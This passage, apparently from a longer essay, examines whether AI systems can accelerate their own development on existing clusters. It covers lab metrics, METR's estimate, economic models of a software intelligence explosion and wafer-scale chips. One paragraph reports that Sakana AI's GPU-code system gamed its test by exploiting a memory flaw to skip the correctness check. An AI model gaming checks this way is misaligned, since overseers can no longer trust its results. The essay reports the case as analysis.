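Gemini models proposed changes that made training Gemini cheaper, and the whole process ran on Google's existing clusters. This is an AI improving its successor in a very small way. All the figures come from Google, and people chose which programs to optimise and which results to use.

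Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar test that the company gives every new model. The model receives a program for training a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can. The faster version must still pass the original tests for correct results. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

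According to a footnote, the 52-fold speedup should not be read as a gain in real training. The result depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Meta's training program already ran at over 40% of peak speed, so it could not have become even three times faster without doing less arithmetic. The comparison between models on the same task is more informative, though it also comes from the company that makes them.

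An automatic score is useful only if a program can't raise it by cheating. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote GPU code, and claimed that the code ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outsiders tested one program that was supposed to be 150 times faster and found that it was about three times slower. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in how the test handled memory, which in some cases let the code avoid the correctness check. If a self-improving AI relied on a similarly flawed test for its own training software, it might keep a change that slowed the software down or damaged the next model.

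Anthropic has also tested AI agents on a more open-ended problem whose results could be scored. The agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000.

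The agents designed every experiment themselves, which goes well beyond speeding up a given program, but humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Two people working ordinary hours would have spent about 80 hours on the problem, a tenth of the agents' time. The method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested how well agents do research when no program can score the result. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for the language model, and further credit for GPUs.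 The human authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One called the methodological choices "bizarre", and the other objected that the agent had tried a few signals, found nothing, and concluded that no such signal existed. The agents had started with hypotheses similar to the authors' own but dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours.

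The agents had no serious trouble with the machines. They ran hundreds of experiments, used hundreds of GPU-hours and repaired rented GPU servers that kept crashing. People had to fix only one fault, in the software that ran the agents. This work was less demanding than running a large job on a machine like Alps, but the agents still did better than expected. In an earlier survey of twelve collaborators, nearly all who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

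More computing probably wouldn't have fixed the papers, since both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent. AI reviewers had also pointed out to the agents many of the weaknesses the humans later found. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results.

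Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. A repeat of one experiment, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, failed in similar ways, so the first setup is less likely to have caused the failures. Stronger models have appeared since. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of a laboratory's progress depends on open questions like these. Anthropic thinks little of it does, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

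### The laboratories' own measures

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, 26% of the work was at this level, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

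The index measures work, and a 26% share of the work may not produce the same share of the progress. Anthropic's figures for code have a similar problem. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and a typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with AI as without it, which the company also considers somewhat too high.

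OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

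Agents already do some of the work of running the clusters they depend on, and Anthropic and OpenAI both find that they are good at it. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause in about two hours by trying one setting at a time, while an engineer would normally have needed two or three days. At OpenAI, one team has stopped holding office hours because so few researchers now bring their technical problems to human support staff.

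Choosing what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done instead. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. For another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

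People have become a bottleneck. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Anthropic reports that human code review now delays its work, and attributes this to Amdahl's law. It mentions interconnect bandwidth only as a possible future limit on progress, alongside chip production and electricity. OpenAI already counts computing power among its limits and thinks it may matter more as the others ease.

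### An outside estimate

Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. By September 2026 its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In November METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gave a higher estimate after examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff from 12 August to 29 October. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside check on any laboratory's claims.

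METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's own index of test results. METR widened the range to between 1.3 and 3 to allow for other uncertainties. It found that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty.

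The estimate could be too high because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest, and because progress during the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Much also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz notes that the data from public models alone could reflect a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, but the public can't test them.

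Readers can't check most of the rest either, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal, and says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

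Even with these doubts, METR's finding is stronger evidence than counts of agents or lines of code, because it concerns how quickly the models improve. Anthropic got this acceleration on conventional clusters, mainly with AI assisting its researchers. McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but the assessment found signs that AI's independent contributions could soon matter more.

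### Who decides what counts as better

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on systems that take part in their own improvement. It distinguished three arrangements. In the first, a person reviews every change. In the second, a program scores changes, and a person checks the outcome and decides what to deploy. In the third, a closed loop, the system proposes, tests and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all the papers described the second arrangement, and closed loops were rare in every area.

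Chen and colleagues think the main reason is that improvement is hard to judge. Self-improvement works best with a reliable check, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, and gets weaker as systems rely more on their own evaluations of their work. The laboratories' results fit this pattern. AlphaEvolve could time its programs and test them for correctness, and the agents in Anthropic's supervision project had a numerical score. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents that had to decide for themselves whether an idea deserved more work, and found that they did this badly.

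A different kind of computer wouldn't supply the missing judgement, though more computing would let agents test more ideas before choosing. The weakest of the three claims about clusters, that the loop can start on them, now has good support, because AI systems running on existing machines are already speeding up work on their successors. The loop isn't closed in the cases made public by December 2026, because people still choose the problems and decide which changes go into the next model. Chen and colleagues caution that a more autonomous system could exist in private, since outsiders see only what laboratories choose to publish.

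## 2025–2026: whether fixed hardware would stall the loop

The loop can start on existing clusters, but a lack of new hardware could limit how far it goes. Agents need processors to run on, and most of their ideas need experiments, which also take computing power. If a laboratory runs more and more agents on the same clusters, the agents may spend much of their time waiting for results.

Some researchers think AI progress could accelerate through better algorithms alone, even on a fixed stock of hardware. This is called a software intelligence explosion. If one happened, regulations that use computing power to identify dangerous models would quickly go out of date.

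### Forethought's condition

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that such an explosion is possible. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson works. The argument starts from AI that can do every task in AI research, which is well beyond what laboratories report today. Eth and Davidson estimate that a cluster able to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and within a few years many millions. The research workforce would jump, and would grow again each time someone reduced the computing power needed to run the model.

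Diminishing returns work against this growth because researchers find the easy improvements first, and later ones take more effort. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with AIs that write research papers. At first the hardware can run one AI, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, those doublings last 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. These times add up to eight months, so in theory the AI would become infinitely efficient by then, though physical limits would stop it earlier.

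Progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before. Eth and Davidson express this with a number r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. One doubling of software then requires multiplying total research by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Twice as many researchers are available to do it. Each doubling therefore takes

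2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With r = 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year and then keeps slowing. Eth and Davidson think AI now improves roughly that fast from software and hardware together. Even a loop that eventually stalls could therefore produce a year of very fast progress. With r = 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and all five take about ten weeks.

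Eth and Davidson estimated r from past human research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Their central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These estimates count only efficiency improvements. Eth and Davidson thought that new abilities and improvements made after the main training run could each raise r by up to a factor of two, which led them to a range of about 1 to 4.

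They then cut the range to between 0.5 and 2, because hardware had been growing throughout the period their data cover. Bigger machines allowed more and larger experiments, so some of the progress that seems to come from human effort may have come from the hardware. They had to judge how much to cut, because nobody has data on a leading laboratory whose hardware stopped growing. The final range includes values well below and well above 1, so it is compatible with either a stall or an explosion.

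Training time could also slow the loop, because a new model may take months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that a laboratory could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. After a 30-fold gain, it could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left to improve the model.

### A ceiling on research labour

Critics of this argument point out that machine learning is an experimental science. Past some point, they say, more researchers only produce a longer queue of untested ideas. Economists can describe this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields:

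Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the computing power available for research and L is research labour, human or AI. The number a sets the weight of computing power, and ρ sets how well one input can stand in for the other. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution:

σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of computing power to labour by σ%. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the inputs are complements, like cooks and ovens.

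Complements put a ceiling on output. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, which leaves only the term for computing power:

Y → (aK^ρ)^(1/ρ) = a^(1/ρ) × K

If a = 0.5 and K and L both start at 1, Y also starts at 1. With ρ = −1, the ceiling is 0.5^(−1) = 2, so even an unlimited number of researchers could only double the pace. With ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5) = 32. The table shows how the pace rises towards the ceiling as labour grows and computing power stays fixed.

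| ρ | σ | Pace with 10× labour | 1,000× labour | 100,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

Any ceiling on research speed eventually ends the acceleration. Once research reaches that ceiling, ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows. A ceiling of 1,024 would still allow enormous progress first, while a ceiling of 2 would allow hardly any.

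Davidson states this version of the objection in order to answer it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that economists' estimates of ρ in the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would imply ceilings of about 2 to 100. Epoch AI had used an estimate of σ = 0.7 for American manufacturing to argue that an explosion would stall before software became ten times more efficient. Davidson rounds the matching ρ to −0.4 and gets a ceiling of about 6, though the unrounded value gives about 5.

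The ceiling also depends heavily on a, which Davidson keeps at 0.5. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of training models. If computing power accounts for the other two-thirds, a is about 0.67, and the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 drops from 32 to below 8.

### Davidson's replies

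Davidson doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research, because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two. An intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by thousands or more. The factories also only added workers, whereas AI systems doing research would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a small survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best one.

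Davidson also notes that estimates over longer periods tend to put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because industries need time to reorganise around whichever input has become plentiful. He thinks fast AIs might reorganise research within days or weeks, though he has no evidence for that speed.

His most important reply is that research needs experiments, and computing power matters only because it runs them. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same cluster can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. The number of experiments can then grow along with the supply of labour, so the formula's fixed K no longer applies.

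Davidson also argues that the ceilings are too low. He lists many ways abundant labour could help on fixed hardware, such as designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early and speeding up every program involved, and he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible. He more or less admits that this is an intuition, and a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

He estimates that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could produce a gain equivalent to 100,000 times more training compute in under a year. He thinks values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar predictions until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests the predictions diverge earlier, since at 1,000 times the labour, the pace is 32 for ρ = 0 and 10 for ρ = −0.2.

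### Estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected figures on staff numbers, wages, GPU rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. They then looked at how much more computing power per employee the companies bought as its price fell relative to wages.

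The companies bought much more, and the estimate of σ was 2.58. By this measure computing power and labour are strong substitutes, so there is no ceiling. Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which the input is the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, and it gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that no amount of labour can make up for missing experiments.

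The two versions disagree because the largest models grew faster than computing power got cheaper. Relative to a researcher's wage, a single FLOP became much cheaper, while an experiment the size of a leading model became more expensive. Over the same years, wages fell as a share of spending. If the relevant input is FLOP, the companies were switching to the cheaper input, as they would if computing power and researchers were substitutes. If it is large experiments, they were spending a growing share on the input that was becoming relatively more expensive, as they would if researchers could not replace it.

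In Whitfill and Wu's model, an explosion is plausible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, one could happen only if new ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The available data don't show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate, that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter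 little if the true ratio had stayed the same over the years, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The figure of 2.58 is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, it fell to 0.89, just within the range where a ceiling exists. They describe the results of this check as qualitatively similar, which is hard to reconcile with their own condition for an explosion.

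Their work is more useful for showing what the dispute depends on. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds the evidence limited. An intelligence explosion looks impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow, and it is unclear whether they do.

### How large experiments have to be

Davidson thinks AI research can keep progressing with small experiments. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. He argues that progress should have slowed if it depended on those experiments, but it has not. According to Forethought's report, OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

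Josephson (2025) is less optimistic in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI. He and his colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab separated compute-independent advances, which help at any scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or do harm until a model is large. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs, is an example of a compute-dependent advance. It seemed unremarkable in 2019, when researchers tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, but many large models later adopted it.

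The team tested several advances on a language model with 165 million parameters. For each, they calculated how much extra compute the model would have needed to reach the same error without it. Without three compute-independent advances together, it would have needed about 3.5 times as much compute. Josephson estimates from earlier studies that the gain from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is 10 to 50 times at large scale. He thinks compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of all gains so far.

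That share is based on very few discoveries, because nearly all the compute-dependent advances he found were the transformer and its derivatives. His team also didn't test the same advances at several sizes, and it measured only the error in initial training. Methods for improving a model afterwards often use smaller models and could behave differently.

Josephson replies to Davidson that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100s. Such experiments can reveal an advance that a university would miss. This weakens Davidson's argument from history, since the experiments that kept progress going were getting larger. But it also means that fixed hardware is less of a handicap than it sounds. A compute-dependent advance needs a large machine, and a laboratory whose clusters had stopped growing would still own some of the largest in the world. A minor experiment today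 would use as much computing power as it took to reveal the transformer's advantages in 2017.

Fixed hardware would rule out advances that help only on machines larger than those the laboratory has. Such advances may have been an important source of progress, because each increase in scale gives researchers new easy improvements to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms for initial training had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale.

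An extreme model shows where this could lead. Let C be a model's capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute, with

C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms raise C until A reaches T. After that, C stays at T² unless computing power increases.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful reading of the same data, in which researchers may have found methods that suit larger machines because their machines kept getting larger. An AI that had to improve itself on fixed hardware would have good reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university researchers already do. DeepSeek-V3 is an ambiguous example. Its final training run used 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 31 million on faster GPUs for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, but Josephson notes that its most helpful methods work best at large scale.

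### Whether data would run out first

Some sceptics expect data to run short before processors do. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, sets out both sides. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, argues that AI research consists of many skills learned through real-world experience, from judging which experiments are worth running to operating a huge cluster. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. He thinks that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, it would take months to gather enough recordings to begin, and the first attempt to use them would fail.

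Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments in which AI models learn by trial and error, says his work depends on scarce human experts. Building environments that teach a model to resist attacks, for example, requires people who are very good at attacking models. He says a company that tries to produce environments too quickly ends up with "slop".

Davidson expects AI to find a way to learn from far less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so efficient learning is possible, and an AI that had mastered it could pick up new fields from a few real examples. As with Byrnes's brain-like algorithm, nobody knows how long the search would take. Davidson also points out that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and that, by some guesses, about 20% of their compute goes into generating data.

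AI research is partly protected from this shortage, because an AI can write thousands of programs, keep those that run faster and pass the tests, and train on them. The shortage is more serious for training the judgement that agents lacked in open-ended research.

Cunningham and colleagues think that acceleration in the near term is more likely to be confined to work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. An AI might then get rapidly better at optimising its own training without getting much better at medicine or management.

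### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues, led by an economist at METR, ask whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. Their answer multiplies three quantities:

1. how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort
2. how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
3. how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

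If the product is above 1, each round of improvement causes a larger one.

For the first, they assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research effort also triples, which gives a ratio of 1. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The data suggest that multiplying training compute by 2.7 raises the score by 6.5 points, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. The loop therefore sustains itself if

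1 × (increase in research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1

so each extra point must raise research effort by at least 15%. The step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 was one point.

There is almost no direct evidence on the size of that increase. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues note that Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit, and Opus 4.8. Anthropic staff later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. The gain per point is then

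4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9%, which is below the threshold. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold. They conclude that the loop probably can't sustain itself yet but seems to be getting stronger. The 9% is an average, and recent points have probably added more than early ones.

This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year when all stages of training are counted. With that figure, the first quantity rises from 1 to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the loop would already exceed. But they also think the fourfold gain in productivity is very likely an overestimate. If the gain was twofold, the increase per point is only about 4%.

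The result is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic was still adding people and hardware during that period, and a loop can speed up progress considerably even if it can't keep accelerating on its own.

A test on NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible, suggests one way the loop could stall. Human contributors' improvements cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. An AI agent found improvements more cheaply at first, but its gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The agent's result comes from a single run, so other agents might do better.

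Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, comes closer to expecting an explosion. He separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of computing power, and shows that both have to improve quickly for an explosion to happen. If only the share of tasks grew, a fixed number of processors would be spread over more and more tasks. If only efficiency improved, the tasks left to humans would limit the pace of research.

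Tadepalli estimates that the range of tasks is growing more than fast enough, but that efficiency is growing only just fast enough, with 1.07 doublings for each doubling of research (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of his 200,000 simulations, which varied the uncertain inputs, though he stresses that this figure is not a probability. His model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and including it would presumably lower the figure.

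### Measurements that would settle it

The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this, and note that it would be cheaper with AI labour than with people. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

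Doubling is too small a change to separate the two sides, though. In the production function with a = 0.5, doubling labour alone multiplies the pace by 1.41 if ρ is 0, by 1.40 if it is −0.2 and by 1.33 if it is −1. The first two are too close to distinguish in practice. A better experiment would give some teams a hundredth of the usual computing power for the same labour. They would work at 10% of the normal pace if ρ is 0, 6% if it is −0.2 and 2% if it is −1. Research results vary so much that even this experiment would need many teams, which agents could supply.

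The trial would also have to last long enough for the teams to change how they work, since Davidson expects the bottleneck to weaken as researchers adapt. The laboratory would then need to test the discoveries on a large model. If advances found in small experiments kept their value there, Davidson's case would be much stronger. If most of them did not, and the large gains came only from teams with large machines, fixed hardware would probably stall the loop early.

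Laboratories could narrow the uncertainty sooner by publishing figures they already have. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his model produces an explosion, more than all his other inputs together. Cunningham and colleagues also ask laboratories to publish the training compute of models released since 2024 and how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running agents. Cunningham's team found no public data on the last of these.

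## 2019–2026: machines built differently, and AI that designs chips

If self-improvement stalls on existing clusters, a different kind of machine might allow it to resume. Some of the machines people asked for around 2000 now exist, including processors with memory beside every core and circuits that imitate neurons. AI has also begun to help design chips, so a self-improving AI might one day design hardware for itself.

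### A processor the size of a wafer

Chip makers normally cut a silicon wafer into many chips. Since 2019 the California company Cerebras has made each wafer into a single processor. Its WSE-3 has about 900,000 small cores with 48 KB of memory each. According to *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026), each core can send messages only to its four neighbours, 32 bits at a time. The design is close to the wafer of cellular automata that Leitl imagined, though Cerebras's customers use these processors mainly for neural networks.

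The design removes the memory bottleneck that Leitl complained about. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* reports that the 2026 model has a memory bandwidth of 129.6 PB/s across three wafers, each with a peak of 25 quadrillion 16-bit FLOP per second. That is about 1.7 bytes per FLOP, roughly 360 times the ratio of NVIDIA's Rubin GPU. It is not far below the 2.7 bytes per FLOP of the SHARC chips Leitl wanted.

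Memory bandwidth matters most when a model generates text for one user, because the processor has to read all the active parameters for every token. In *WaferLLM*, He, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran an 8-billion-parameter model at 2,700 tokens per second on an older Cerebras wafer, the WSE-2. SIGOPS's *Wafer-Scale AI Compute*, an overview by the same team, reports 260 tokens per second for the same model on eight A100 GPUs of the same manufacturing generation. Sixteen A100s were slower than eight because the GPUs then had to communicate over the network between servers.

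Even so, the wafer's memory bandwidth would allow it to run much faster. The WSE-2 could in theory read the model's 16 GB of parameters in less than a millionth of a second, but each token took about 370 millionths. Most of the remaining time goes to other work, such as passing messages from core to core and waiting for earlier operations to finish. A core may be more than a thousand steps away from the data it needs, and reading memory that far away is about a thousand times slower than reading its own.

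Programmers therefore have to plan where everything goes. A router on the WSE-2 can address only 32 destinations directly, and a badly timed route change can leave cores waiting for each other forever. WaferLLM needed about 7,000 lines of CSL, Cerebras's low-level language. Software designed for GPUs or for other chips with many cores ran 100 to 400 times slower. Users can also write ordinary PyTorch programs, but *Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on the Cerebras CS-3* (2026) describes researchers turning to CSL because the available tools didn't suit their matrices.

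### One fast stream or many slower ones

A machine can be very fast for one user without producing more text in total. *MeshRT* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured both single-user speed and total output on the WSE-3, comparing each Cerebras system with 20 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, which use about the same amount of power. In the table, "one stream" is the speed for a single user on a machine set up for fast replies. The totals are for machines set up to serve as many users as possible.

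| Model | One stream, GPUs | One stream, wafers | Total writing, GPUs | Total writing, wafers | Total reading, GPUs | Total reading, wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 355 | 2,163 | 13,000 | 30,000 | 1.5 million | 163,000 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 393 | 2,770 | 123,000 | 173,000 | 5.9 million | 308,000 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 243 | 1,085 | 110,000 | 63,000 | 5.3 million | 261,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 276 | 1,647 | 138,000 | 159,000 | 7.4 million | 338,000 |

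All figures are in tokens per second. The wafers generated text 4.5 to 7 times faster for a single user, but their advantage in total output was small and disappeared for one model. The GPUs processed input 9 to 22 times faster in total. Input processing handles many tokens at once in large matrix multiplications, so it depends mainly on arithmetic, and GPUs provide more arithmetic for the same power. Agents read many logs and files, so the wafers' slower input processing is a serious weakness for automated research.

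The comparison is rough. The team measured one group of GPUs and assumed that the total would grow in proportion to the number of GPUs, which favours the GPUs. It also projected the wafer results for the two largest models from tests on two wafers. The H200 is two generations older than Rubin.

Wafers also use their memory inefficiently. GPT-OSS-20B has a little over 10 GB of parameters but needs four wafers with a total of 176 GB of memory, largely because every core keeps a full copy of its program. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, notes that the newest system still has only 44 GB per wafer.

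Better software greatly increased total output. In the same measurements, WaferLLM's best total for GPT-OSS-120B was 2,843 tokens per second, one fifty-sixth of MeshRT's. WaferLLM couldn't replace finished requests with new ones during a run or spread a model's experts across the wafer. Someone who tested the hardware with the 2025 software could have concluded that it was hopeless for serving many users. An AI that was good at programming might find similar gains on other unusual machines.

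In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol was available on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed. At that rate, a million tokens of reasoning would take 22 minutes instead of more than five hours. According to Cerebras (2026), several wafers each hold some of the model's layers and pass their results to the next wafer, much like pipeline parallelism on a GPU cluster.

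Whole tasks speed up less than the model does. In Cerebras's own tests, the faster model completed professional tasks 5.6 times as fast and difficult exam questions 6.9 times as fast. If the model itself ran 14 times as fast on the professional tasks, Amdahl's law implies that about 12% of the original time went to steps that didn't speed up, such as running tools. Even an infinitely fast model would then complete those tasks less than nine times as fast. That limit would be higher if the model's own speedup in these tests was less than 14 times.

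OpenAI says its researchers used to run a batch of experiments overnight and read the results in the morning, but can now get through several rounds in a working day. That is plausible when most of the delay comes from the model writing code or reading results, but a training experiment that needs nine hours on GPUs still takes that long.

AMD and Cerebras announced in July 2026 that they would combine the two kinds of hardware in one service (AMD, 2026). AMD's GPUs would provide high total throughput, and Cerebras's wafers would generate text quickly. Goertzel suggested a similar division of work in 2001.

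### Training on wafers

The largest completed wafer-scale training run with published details appears to be for a 70-billion-parameter Arabic and English model. *Jais 2* (2026), a report by the team that built it, says the final run used up to 64 CS-2 systems, each containing one WSE-2. The training data contained about 2.2 trillion tokens. If the model saw each token once, training took about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a seventh of what Apertus took on Alps.

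A model this large, with its gradients and optimiser state, doesn't fit in a wafer's memory, so the system uses weight streaming. A separate memory store keeps the parameters and broadcasts them to every wafer one layer at a time. Each wafer works on different text, and the network adds up the gradients on the way back to the store. This method uses only data parallelism, whereas GPU clusters also need tensor and pipeline parallelism for large models. *Jais 2* reports that 64 systems were close to 64 times faster than one, but it gives no measurements and lists Cerebras among the model's developers.

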